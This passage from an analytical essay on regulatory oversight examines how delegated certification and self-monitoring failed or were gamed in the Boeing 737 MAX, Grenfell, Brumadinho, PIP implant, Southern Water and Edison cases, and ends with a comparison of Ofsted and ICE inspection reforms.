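Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made it less stable than earlier 737s in some conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor although the aircraft carried two, and pilots were largely unaware that it existed.

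The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design, but it has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this delegation changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some of them employed by manufacturers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that began in 2005, it authorises a company, which then chooses the people. Boeing appointed, managed and paid about 1,500 representatives who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. They communicated with the agency's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to keep the specialists from receiving too many queries.

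The FAA was supposed to keep the unfamiliar and safety-critical work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international review panel found that the delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 Boeing representatives.

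Boeing's representatives knew a good deal about MCAS that the FAA did not.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | Investigators found no evidence that the representative who agreed to this told the FAA |
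| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS for low speeds | Hours later, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered aircraft with a sensor warning that it knew did not work | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

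Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the simulator result mattered a great deal, but Boeing had no obligation to share it. The committee's staff accepted that withholding some of the other information broke no rule either. The representatives' job was to check that designs complied with regulations, and they could do that job as written without telling the regulator about the most dangerous aspect of the aircraft.

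Fear probably contributed too. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". In answer to another question, 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. These engineers depended on Boeing for their whole income, whereas an auditor who annoys a client may lose only one contract. Boeing was also racing to compete with a new Airbus, and the MAX programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

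Some representatives raised concerns inside the company, including one who asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. This is some evidence in favor of delegation, since people close to the design spotted the flaw years before the crashes. But they had no direct way to pass on concerns that their managers had dismissed.

### What the FAA had been told

The FAA had repeated warnings that its oversight of delegation was weak. In November 2011 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the new programme. In 2013 regulators grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after battery fires. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered how bad such a fire could be and that the FAA's reviewers had not noticed the omission. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the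 FAA's checks on delegated companies often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks.

That December Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, some of which concerned representatives who had argued the company's side. The two most senior people in its delegated unit had to stop advocating for Boeing. The fine was unlikely to change the company's priorities, because it had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the previous five years. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions with jobs to protect warned, accurately, that the office overseeing Boeing put few resources into oversight.

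The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, as in disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In the case of MCAS, officials may have been uninformed rather than captured, because they approved a manual without knowing the system had been redesigned. The two problems need different remedies, since more independence from Boeing would not have informed those officials of the redesign, and a duty to disclose test results would not have stopped managers from overruling experts.

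The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* provides some of the corroboration that a partisan staff report needs. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, according to Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). The auditors also wrote that Boeing's set-up did not ensure that its delegated staff were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

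Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. But a jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the department's request.

### Boeing gets its authority back

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it had concerns about production quality. But it left the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place and renewed it for three years from June 2025. The agency had seen improvement in most of the areas it reviewed, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

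From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that, in eight months of data, production quality was comparable whether the agency or Boeing issued the certificates. It returned the task to Boeing in full from 20 July.

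The similar results don't show how Boeing's staff will behave once the comparison has stopped, because everyone at Boeing knew whose week it was and the FAA watched the production line throughout. Alternation is still a good way to compare overseers, as the studies of state and federal bank supervisors showed, and it improves on the agency's earlier method. The FAA had tried to return the authority in 2023. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the inspector general found the agency had no objective criteria for doing so and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which ended that attempt.

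None of this deals directly with the MCAS failure, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design. A MAX built exactly to that design would still have had the dangerous software.

The case for keeping some delegation is practical. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. If the agency did all the certification work itself, it would either approve very few aircraft or approve them without understanding them well.

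### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire that began in a fridge-freezer spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats owned by a London council, and killed 72 people. The council's management company had covered the building in combustible cladding and insulation a year earlier. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined how those products had obtained their certificates.

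Manufacturers paid for the tests and the certificates. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a privatised former government laboratory, ran fire tests. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) then issued certificates, which architects and building inspectors consulted instead of reading the test results. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council inspectors, also certified products.

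All three main manufacturers misled the market, in different ways:

- Arconic made the cladding panels. In 2005 it tested them folded into a "cassette", the shape later used on the tower, and they burned disastrously, as Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* recounts. The inquiry found that Arconic had withheld information about the panels' fire performance while exploiting what it saw as weak British regulation.
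- Celotex made most of the insulation boards. In 2014 it tested a wall to which it had added fire-resistant boards, and it did so with the BRE's "complicity", in the inquiry's words as The Independent quotes them.
- Kingspan made a smaller part of the insulation, called K15. It changed the product but went on claiming test results that the new version had never achieved. The claims appeared in its brochures and in certificates from both the BBA and LABC, according to the law firm Beale & Co. Nobody ran the relevant large-scale test on a wall containing the new version until March 2015.

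This was mostly gaming by the manufacturers, and the inquiry accepted that Arconic and Kingspan had deceived the BBA. But according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence*, the inquiry also found that the BBA had "an inappropriate desire to please its customers" and had let them propose misleading wording for their own certificates. The inquiry thought robust procedures would have defeated the deception. This is more plausible for the wording, which the BBA could have checked against the test reports, than for a test that a manufacturer had hidden.

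The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also examined the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assessed whether certification bodies such as the BBA were competent. The inquiry concluded that the service had relied too much on the candour of the organisations it was assessing, the same weakness seen in the certification bodies themselves.

Private certifiers only partly explain the failure, because the building inspectors for the refurbishment of this public building worked for the council. The inquiry found that they had not properly scrutinised the design or materials and bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition. The officer in charge said he had handled up to 130 projects at once. The failure looks more like the result of overwork and a lack of expertise than of capture.

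Public inspectors also faced commercial pressure. Since the 1980s, English builders have been able to choose a private inspector instead of the council's, so council departments have had to compete for fees. The inquiry thought this gave council inspectors a conflict of interest similar to the private inspectors'. A government-funded test in 2001 showed that panels like Grenfell's burned violently, but ministers and officials in central government neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The inquiry's chairman described "decades of failure" by government, according to NZ Herald.

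Anyone who wanted to fix the system by returning certification to public hands would therefore have to explain why the public parts of it failed too. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that the inquiry called the manufacturers' dishonesty "one very significant reason" for the cladding, but did not call it the only reason.

### The dam at Brumadinho

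On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil, and killed 270 people. Many of them worked for the dam's owner, the mining company Vale, which had put offices and a canteen downstream. Brazilian rules required mining companies to file regular declarations that their dams were stable. Vale paid the Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to assess the Brumadinho dam, and TÜV SÜD's engineers declared it stable in June and September 2018.

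Engineers describe a dam's stability with a factor of safety, the strength of the material divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3 against the kind of sudden collapse that eventually happened, in which solid waste starts to behave like a liquid. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09, which worried its engineers. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, one of them told colleagues that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the dam's safety certification. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. They accepted a lower minimum and signed.

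Here the overseer itself describes reappointment pressure. The engineers also had the example of Tractebel, another engineering firm that, according to prosecutors, Vale had replaced after it refused to go along with a lower standard. If the engineers had refused to sign, the client's mine would have had to stop work immediately. In Tirole's model, such high stakes make an honest report harder to get.

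Vale's own staff also knew about the low safety factor of 1.09. The regulator had the signed declaration, which was less likely to alarm it than the other documents. Still, hindsight may make the danger look more obvious than it was. A panel of engineers that Vale's lawyers commissioned found that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed, and a safety factor of 1.09 cannot show whether or when a dam will collapse.

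Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, about $7 billion, to settle claims by the state of Minas Gerais and other public bodies. It later paid $55.9 million to settle a case in which the SEC, the American financial regulator, accused it of misleading investors about the safety of its dams. State prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide in 2020, including five from TÜV SÜD, and the criminal case then passed to the federal courts. In 2024 an appeals court dropped the charges against Vale's former chief executive, and prosecutors appealed. Six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anybody over the deaths. Victims' families have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the company denies liability. The emails are authentic, but prosecutors have not proved their account of who was criminally responsible.

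### Breast implants and the visit by appointment

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. European law let a manufacturer sell such implants once a certifier of its choice had approved its design file and quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which is a separate company from TÜV SÜD.

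TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff used the notice to hide the evidence. The certifier saw tidy paperwork describing the approved gel but never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. Those records were more likely to reveal the fraud, because a company that buys far less approved gel than its implants need must be filling them with something else. The fraud came to light in 2010, when French public inspectors went to the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

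Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have found out:

| Court | Year | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 2017 | A certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must do whatever is necessary once it has evidence that a device may not comply |
| German Federal Court of Justice | 2017 | Rejected a patient's claim |
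| German Federal Court of Justice | 2020 | A certifier that breaches its duties can owe patients damages. The court sent a health insurer's case back to a lower court |
| Paris Court of Appeal | 2021 | TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

The 2017 European ruling gives certifiers a reason not to look very hard, because they can limit their duties if they have to investigate only after coming across something suspicious. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, overseers make a secret deal to take payment and stop monitoring. This rule could have a similar effect without such a deal. But the court had to interpret the law as it stood, which allowed surprise visits without requiring them. Making certifiers liable for every fraud they missed might also have left few companies willing to do the job. The European Union later changed the rules for medical-device certifiers.

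The FDA, a public regulator, had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in America. It found a series of manufacturing faults and sent a warning letter. The inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the silicone fraud, but it gave a European overseer reason to look more closely at the company.

### The approvals nobody investigates

Because these inquiries all began with a disaster, they cannot show how often certification fails. Suppose 900 of 1,000 dam certifiers worry about losing their clients, and two of the dams collapse. Both collapses will probably involve a worried certifier, even if the worrying makes no difference to safety. To learn whether it matters, an investigator would need to know how many certifiers of the other 998 dams were also worried.

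Although 39% of Boeing's representatives perceived undue pressure, the FAA's own staff reported something similar. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents from the agency's certification service said that external pressures got in the way of safety decisions. The questions were different, and only a quarter of those invited to the wider staff survey took part, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that pressure is unique to delegated certification.

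Delegated certification also has a good safety record to weigh against the MAX. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Over roughly 20 years, deaths per passenger carried fell by 95%. This record would be hard to explain if delegation routinely produced dangerous aircraft.

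The record proves less than the FAA suggested when its acting head repeated it to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second crash. It covers only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out all 346 people who died on the two MAX flights, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics also deserve much of the credit for the record. Aviation authorities elsewhere delegate certification too, so there is no obvious comparison. The record does suggest that delegation can work for long periods when the technology is familiar, but it is weaker evidence about a new system such as MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the good years had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

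The inquiries give mixed evidence on whether public inspectors would have done better. The international panel that reviewed the MAX thought FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known all the details of MCAS. But FAA reviewers examined Boeing's safety assessment of the 787's batteries and missed the flaw. A public inspector also missed the cladding at Grenfell. At PIP, however, public inspectors found the fraud after surgeons gave them a reason to visit.

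Brazil provides rare evidence about safety certificates for structures that had not failed. Stability declarations came due again in March 2019, two months after the Brumadinho collapse, and by April the national mining agency had suspended operations at dozens of dams that lacked a valid one. The dams' condition is unlikely to have changed much in the six months since the previous declarations. Some of those earlier declarations were probably too generous, and some engineers who had just seen colleagues jailed probably refused to sign for dams that were reasonably safe. Only independent measurements at each dam could show how common each was.

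Investigators could learn from near misses much of what they learn from disasters. On the day before the Indonesian crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew switched off the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving and landed safely. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention switching off the power, so the next crew never learned what had saved the flight. To avoid relying on such luck, a regulator could pick a few approvals at random each year, including ones where nothing had gone wrong, and investigate them as thoroughly as a crash.

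## Water and electricity companies under performance targets

Households cannot switch water companies, because only one company's pipes reach each house. When the British government privatised the water companies of England and Wales in 1989, it therefore created a regulator, Ofwat, to limit what they could charge. State commissions do a similar job for electricity companies in most of America. Many of these regulators also attach rewards and penalties to measured results, which gives utilities a reason to improve their service but also to doctor their figures.

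### How a price control works

Every five years each water company sends Ofwat a business plan, and Ofwat decides how much the company may collect from its customers. Roughly,

allowed revenue = running costs + wear on assets + *rK* + rewards − penalties,

where *K* is the value Ofwat assigns to the company's pipes and plants, and *r* is the rate of return it allows investors. A company that spends less than Ofwat expected keeps some of the difference, and Ofwat can use the lower costs to set lower bills at the next review. This encourages efficiency, but a company can also save money by not repairing its pumps. Performance targets are meant to make that kind of neglect expensive.

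Ofwat (2019) sets out the targets for Southern Water, which serves parts of south-east England. In 2017–18 Southern's target was no more than 158 minor pollution incidents. Ofwat charged nothing for exceeding the target by up to 17 incidents, then £23,113 for each incident above 175, up to 280.

| Incidents in the year | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| 150 | Nothing |
| 170 | Nothing, although it has missed the target |
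| 200 | 25 × £23,113 = about £578,000 |
| 280 | 105 × £23,113 = about £2.43 million |
| 400 | Still £2.43 million |

After 280 incidents, this target gives the company no reason to prevent another. Southern reported 131, which was 27 fewer than the target, and paid no penalty. This target carried only penalties, but companies can earn rewards on some others. If it had also offered rewards, at the same rate per incident as the penalties, Southern would have earned about £624,000.

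Sewage works that failed could cost Southern far more. One target covered the share of the region's sewage load that went to works meeting their pollution limits. Southern owed nothing at 99.9% but £16.8 million at 99.8%, so one failed works could cost it the full amount.

### Empty pipes at the sewage works

Southern Water had 365 sewage treatment works, and about 300 of them had numerical limits on their discharges. The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law in England, used to be responsible for sampling the treated water. At the beginning of 2009 it handed the job to the water companies under a scheme called operator self-monitoring.

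Sometimes a sampler arrives and finds no flow to sample, perhaps because of maintenance. Under the agency's guidance, this "no flow event" counted as a pass, and the company did not have to try again another day. A separate sampling programme under European law did require another visit.

Southern's staff learned to create no-flow events on purpose. Operational staff should not have known the sampling dates, but lists circulated inside the company. Before a sampler was due, staff took wastewater by tanker to another works, or sent treated water back through the plant so that none came out. Some employees felt pressure from senior managers to do this. Emails show that the practice went on between 2010 and 2017.

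Of the 584 no-flow events in those years, Southern later judged that its staff had very probably staged 99 and had probably staged another 71. The company made this assessment itself, although outside consultants reviewed its method. Adding the suspect events raised the number of failed works in 2013–14 from 5 to 12, out of 298. In 2015–16 Southern had reported that all its sewage load went to compliant works and had told the public that its compliance was the best in its history. The corrected figure was 97.41%, low enough for the full £16.8 million penalty.

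Ofwat calculated that the staged events had saved Southern Water £75 million in penalties. It learned of them indirectly, after years in which the performance figures had caused no concern. The Environment Agency was already investigating Southern's compliance data when Ofwat formally demanded documents about the sewage works in June 2017. While gathering them, Southern found emails about the sampling and told Ofwat in March 2018.

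In October 2019 Ofwat set Southern Water a penalty of £37.7 million, its largest ever relative to a company's size. Ofwat reduced the cash fine to £3 million because Southern agreed to compensate customers instead. Southern also had to return £91.2 million to customers, but this was the £75 million it should have paid earlier, adjusted for inflation and delay.

That was a weak deterrent. Suppose a company avoids £75 million in penalties and expects, if caught, to repay the money and lose another £37.7 million. Cheating is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 75/(75 + 37.7), or about 67%. The calculation leaves out prosecution and damage to the company's reputation, and part of the £37.7 million was for running the works badly. But Ofwat had already fined Southern £20.3 million in February 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer-service data, according to Utility Week's *Breakdown*.

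### What the criminal court punished

In July 2021 a court fined Southern £90 million for a different offence, discharging untreated sewage into the sea off Kent and into the Solent. The sentencing judge counted 6,971 discharges from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015 (Johnson, 2021, *Environment Agency -v- Southern Water Services Limited*).

Sewage works have storm tanks for heavy rain, and may use them only when sewage arrives faster than the rate the works must be able to treat. At Southern Water's Eastchurch works, on the Isle of Sheppey, that rate was 219 litres a second. Someone had fixed a board across the inlet channel, which cut the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second. The rest went to the storm tanks, and when they filled up, untreated sewage spilled into the environment. This happened 257 times in six years, while Southern consistently reported no spills to the Environment Agency.

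A manager at Southern explained that "end of pipe compliance" had "always been king". The company concentrated on the quality of the water it treated, which affected its income, and neglected the sewage it did not treat. Johnson found that this was the motive for the offences. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect, but at Southern some of the performance that was rewarded was also fictitious.

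Southern blamed negligence, citing permits as long as 80 pages and equipment that struggled in sewage works conditions. Johnson rejected this explanation because staff at many sites had reported the problems and directors must have known about the company's earlier convictions. Southern already had 168 convictions and cautions, and Johnson concluded that fines of up to a few million pounds had not changed its behaviour. Its employees had also obstructed investigators on instructions from managers or the company's solicitor.

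To set the fine, Johnson started with £99 million for the offences. He added £36 million, an estimate of what customers had paid for treatment that never took place, then reduced the total by a third because Southern had pleaded guilty.

Southern appeared before the same judge again in July 2026. In *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*, Johnson (2026) referred to the company's "extensive criminal record". The new case concerned five major pollution incidents between 2019 and 2021, according to the government's notice of the sentence. Southern had failed to maintain pumps and had been slow to report the pollution. These incidents happened before the £90 million fine, so they don't show whether the fine changed the company's conduct.

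### Why the rules invited it

Under self-monitoring, Southern took its own samples and faced penalties for bad results. The no-flow rule let staff pass a test without falsifying a laboratory reading, and the penalties made it worth hiring a tanker to empty the pipe. If the Environment Agency had treated an empty pipe as a missed test and sent someone back unannounced, Southern would have gained very little by staging one.

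Self-sampling combined with Ofwat's penalties does not explain all the misreporting. The 2008 fine was for misreporting that happened before companies took their own samples. Staff also had a reason to hide failures even without Ofwat's penalties, because a failed treatment works could lead to prosecution. Other water companies worked under the same rules, but one company's emails can't show how many of them did the same thing.

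Self-monitoring also gives a public inspectorate more time for other tasks. Southern alone had hundreds of works to sample. A regulator could leave the routine sampling to the companies and add random back-checks like those in Gujarat.

### Edison's unhappy customers

Southern California Edison, an electricity company, earned bonuses for good service between 1997 and 2003 under a scheme called performance-based ratemaking. If surveys showed that customers were satisfied, the company could charge them more. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also rewarded a good record on employee safety.

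Staff in Edison's planning department erased or changed the phone numbers of unhappy customers so that the survey could not reach them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*. Even honest interviewers could get a false result, because the company being judged supplied the list of people to call. Edison also admitted that employees had falsified health and safety data, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Regulators fine SoCal Edison over faked data* (2008). A bonus for few injuries gives staff a reason not to record them, which makes it harder to identify dangerous jobs.

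Whistle-blowers exposed the scheme by writing to the company, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *Edison pays the price for mistakes* (2008). When Edison made the fraud public in March 2004, it said at least 12 employees had taken part, none of them managers. It had told regulators a week earlier that two supervisors were involved and that other managers might have seemed to tolerate the fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison Scam Was Broader Than Disclosed*. The commission's staff later found evidence that managers expected high scores "by any means necessary", as the Los Angeles Times' *Wider Scale of Faked Data Seen at Edison* reports.

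In September 2008 the commission imposed a package worth $146 million, which CPUC (2008) called a penalty, although only $30 million of it was a fine. Edison had to refund about $81 million to customers, including all $28 million it had received for customer satisfaction. Most of the remainder was bonuses it had claimed but not yet received, including $20 million for customer satisfaction, according to the CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards*.

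A judge at the commission had wanted a total of $237 million. Edison argued for $51.9 million, saying that the fraud had done little harm and was not widespread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison argues for lower fine*. A false satisfaction score is less harmful than a sewage spill, but customers paid for the bonuses, and the people whose phone numbers disappeared were the ones whose complaints it was most important to record.

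Staff at both companies knew about the manipulation for years, but the regulators needed letters or internal emails to find it. A regulator that protects whistle-blowers and has a legal right to see internal documents may therefore learn more than one that studies only the reported figures.

### What improved

English and Welsh water companies have improved on several measures that Ofwat rewards. Sewer flooding inside homes and businesses has fallen by 43% in recent years, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* (2026). Leakage has fallen over the long term, and companies have improved on supply interruptions. Drinking water met the required standards in 99.97% of tests. But the companies had 2,991 pollution incidents in 2025, including 84 serious ones.

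It is unclear from these trends how much the incentives contributed, because companies also spent money, bought better equipment and faced public anger over the same period, and there are no similar companies without targets for comparison. Gaming is a less likely explanation for the flooding figure than for a pass rate for sewage works, since people whose homes flood with sewage will probably complain. The drinking water results are less clear, because companies take those samples themselves, as they do at sewage works.

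American electricity companies allow a better comparison, because states adopted incentive regulation at different times and in different forms. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found in 2010 that such regulation was associated with longer power cuts, except where regulators had also set standards for service quality. This suggests that quality targets can prevent some of the neglect that price limits encourage.

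Evidence on costs needs more caution, because a company that spends less for the same measured output may have become more efficient or may have put off maintenance in a way the measures do not capture. Southern's costs would have looked low while it was neglecting the 17 sites in the criminal case, but it later spent well over £100 million repairing them.

### Was Ofwat captured?

Critics of English water regulation often say that the companies captured it. Some point to staff who move between Ofwat and the companies, and others to regulators' dependence on company data. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee said they were particularly concerned that a planned new regulator might be captured, and they wanted better checks on the data that companies supply. The committee's summary, *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution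 reporting*, calls for limits on recruitment between the regulator and the companies.

Staff moving between regulators and companies is weak evidence of capture on its own, since the prospect of a private job seems to make some officials lenient and others strict. Reliance on company data is a more serious problem, but it can leave a regulator uninformed without making it biased. Ofwat did pursue Southern Water once it had the emails.

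In December 2024 the Office for Environmental Protection, an independent watchdog, concluded that the environment ministry (Defra), the Environment Agency and Ofwat had all failed to comply with environmental law in overseeing sewage overflows. This shows that oversight was too weak at all three bodies, but not that any of them was serving the companies.

Another explanation is that Ofwat was doing what Parliament and ministers wanted. The law requires it to protect consumers and to make sure that companies can finance their work, and bills are the part of its work that voters notice most. Customers' bills rise soon after a company builds a treatment plant, but neglecting an existing plant may cause no visible trouble for years. Ministers still press for low bills. In November 2026 the government said that the environment secretary had taken the "unprecedented step" of setting expectations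 for the next price review, and had warned companies to offer better value to struggling households (Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds*).

The two explanations predict different prices. If Stigler was right about capture, the regulator should have allowed the companies generous prices, whereas a regulator under political pressure should have kept prices low. Either explanation could account for weak enforcement against pollution, so that evidence does not help us choose between them.

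Low bills are a poor excuse for Southern Water's discharges of untreated sewage. Customers had paid the company to treat that sewage, and its profit before interest and tax was £213 million in 2019–20. Low bills may be a better explanation at companies that asked Ofwat for money to replace old equipment and did not get it.

### Replacing Ofwat

Sir Jon Cunliffe led a government-commissioned review of the water sector, which reported in July 2025. He called for a "fundamental reset" and the abolition of Ofwat, according to Mondaq's *'A New Vision For Water'*. The government accepted many of his recommendations in a January 2026 policy paper. It plans a single regulator that would take over Ofwat's work and the water duties of the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and Natural England. Ofwat welcomed the plan.

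Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* describes how each company would have its own supervisory team in continuous contact with it. A team that knows one company well should be harder to fool with a good annual figure, but this closeness also raises the risk of capture. The committee therefore wanted strict recruitment rules and outside scrutiny of the regulator's decisions.

Ministers promised in 2025 to end operator self-monitoring and move to what they called open monitoring. The Independent's *Water companies to undergo 'MOTs'* reports that the new regulator would also have a chief engineer and carry out hands-on checks of infrastructure, so that companies "are not marking their own homework". An engineer inspecting a works might well find a board across an inlet, but the visit wouldn't show whether there will be any water in the outlet pipe on the day of a test, so the sampling rules still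 matter. In November 2026 the committee was still asking for third-party verification of company data.

The committee opposed ever larger fines because paying them may leave a company with less money to repair its works. It preferred closer intervention in failing companies and a credible threat of special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator takes over while services continue. Johnson had been prepared to accept that his fine might put Southern's future in doubt. Special administration threatens investors and managers more directly than a fine, but only if they believe ministers will use it.

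Ministers had promised a Water Bill for 2026, and in September they added a plan to remove old limits on state ownership of water companies, according to Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026). By 2 December the government had still not published the bill, as the opposition Liberal Democrats complained in *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, so Ofwat remained in charge. Southern had finished the work it promised in 2019, including more than 1,000 actions at 293 sewage works, but Ofwat (2026) required it to produce another plan for complying with its wastewater obligations.

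## What happened when oversight arrangements were changed

Ofwat's replacement does not exist yet, so nobody can say whether it will do better. Other governments reformed their oversight years ago, and some of those reforms produced usable evidence. But those governments usually changed several things at once and often measured nothing beforehand.

### Ofsted drops its contractors

Ofsted inspects schools and colleges in England. For most of its history it contracted out much of this work by tender, at first to many agencies. The Conversation's *Plans to renationalise school inspectors under Ofsted could help assure quality* describes handbooks meant to base inspection on explicit criteria and rely less on professional judgment. Ofsted never had enough inspectors of its own to check the contractors' work closely.

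By 2009 three companies, CfBT, Serco and Tribal, held all of Ofsted's contracts for inspecting schools and further education. These were worth about £30 million a year, according to SecEd's *School leaders welcome end of outsourced Ofsted inspections*. The companies supplied some 3,000 inspectors, while Ofsted employed about 300.

Ofsted let the contracts lapse in August 2015. It explained in *Plans to manage school and further education inspections in-house* that it wanted more direct control over inspectors' "selection, training and quality assurance". FE Week, a trade newspaper, reported concerns that inspectors had been ignoring Ofsted's guidance, including an instruction to stop grading individual lessons. The reform mainly changed who chose and managed the inspectors, since many of the same people went on inspecting under direct contracts with Ofsted. But Ofsted did not keep 1,200 of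 the existing inspectors, 40% of the total, according to Tes' *Ofsted cuts more than 100 FE inspectors*.

It is hard to tell whether inspections became more consistent, because Ofsted changed much else in the same month. It introduced a common inspection framework and shorter visits to good schools, led by its own staff (Ofsted, 2015). Inspectors began these visits by assuming the school was still good, according to Ofsted's *The future of education inspection*. Any change in schools' grades after 2015 might have come from the new rules.

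Ofsted later tested consistency by sending two inspectors to judge the same school separately, and they agreed at 22 of 24 schools. But the test used only Ofsted's permanent staff, and Ofsted had not run one on the contractors' inspectors for comparison. Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023), in *Are some school inspectors more lenient than others?*, examined more than 30,000 inspections between 2011 and 2019 and found that permanent staff gave harsher grades than freelance inspectors. Permanent staff may have visited more troubled schools, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that ending the contracts was enough to make inspectors judge alike.

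In 2017 Ofsted also took back inspections of nurseries and childminders from two contractors. Yet Jones (2016), in *Early years inspection and registration from April 2017*, wrote that the contractors had "successfully" carried out most of these inspections since 2010. An inspectorate may want control of its inspectors even when it has no public complaint about the contractor.

### Two teams in the same detention centres

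American immigration detention is a better comparison, because a contractor and a public office inspected the same facilities. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people in centres and jails run mostly by private companies or local governments. The division of ICE that manages detention hired a company, the Nakamoto Group, to inspect these facilities. A separate part of ICE, the Office of Detention Oversight, also sent inspectors.

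The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared the two in DHS OIG's *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018).

| | Nakamoto | Office of Detention Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities inspected each year | About 100 | About 30 |
| Usual team, over three days | 3 to 5 people | 6 or 7 people |
| Standards covered | 39 to 42 | 15 or 16 |
| Standards per inspector | About 10 | 2 or 3 |
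| Deficiencies found at the same 29 facilities in 2016 | 209 | 475 |

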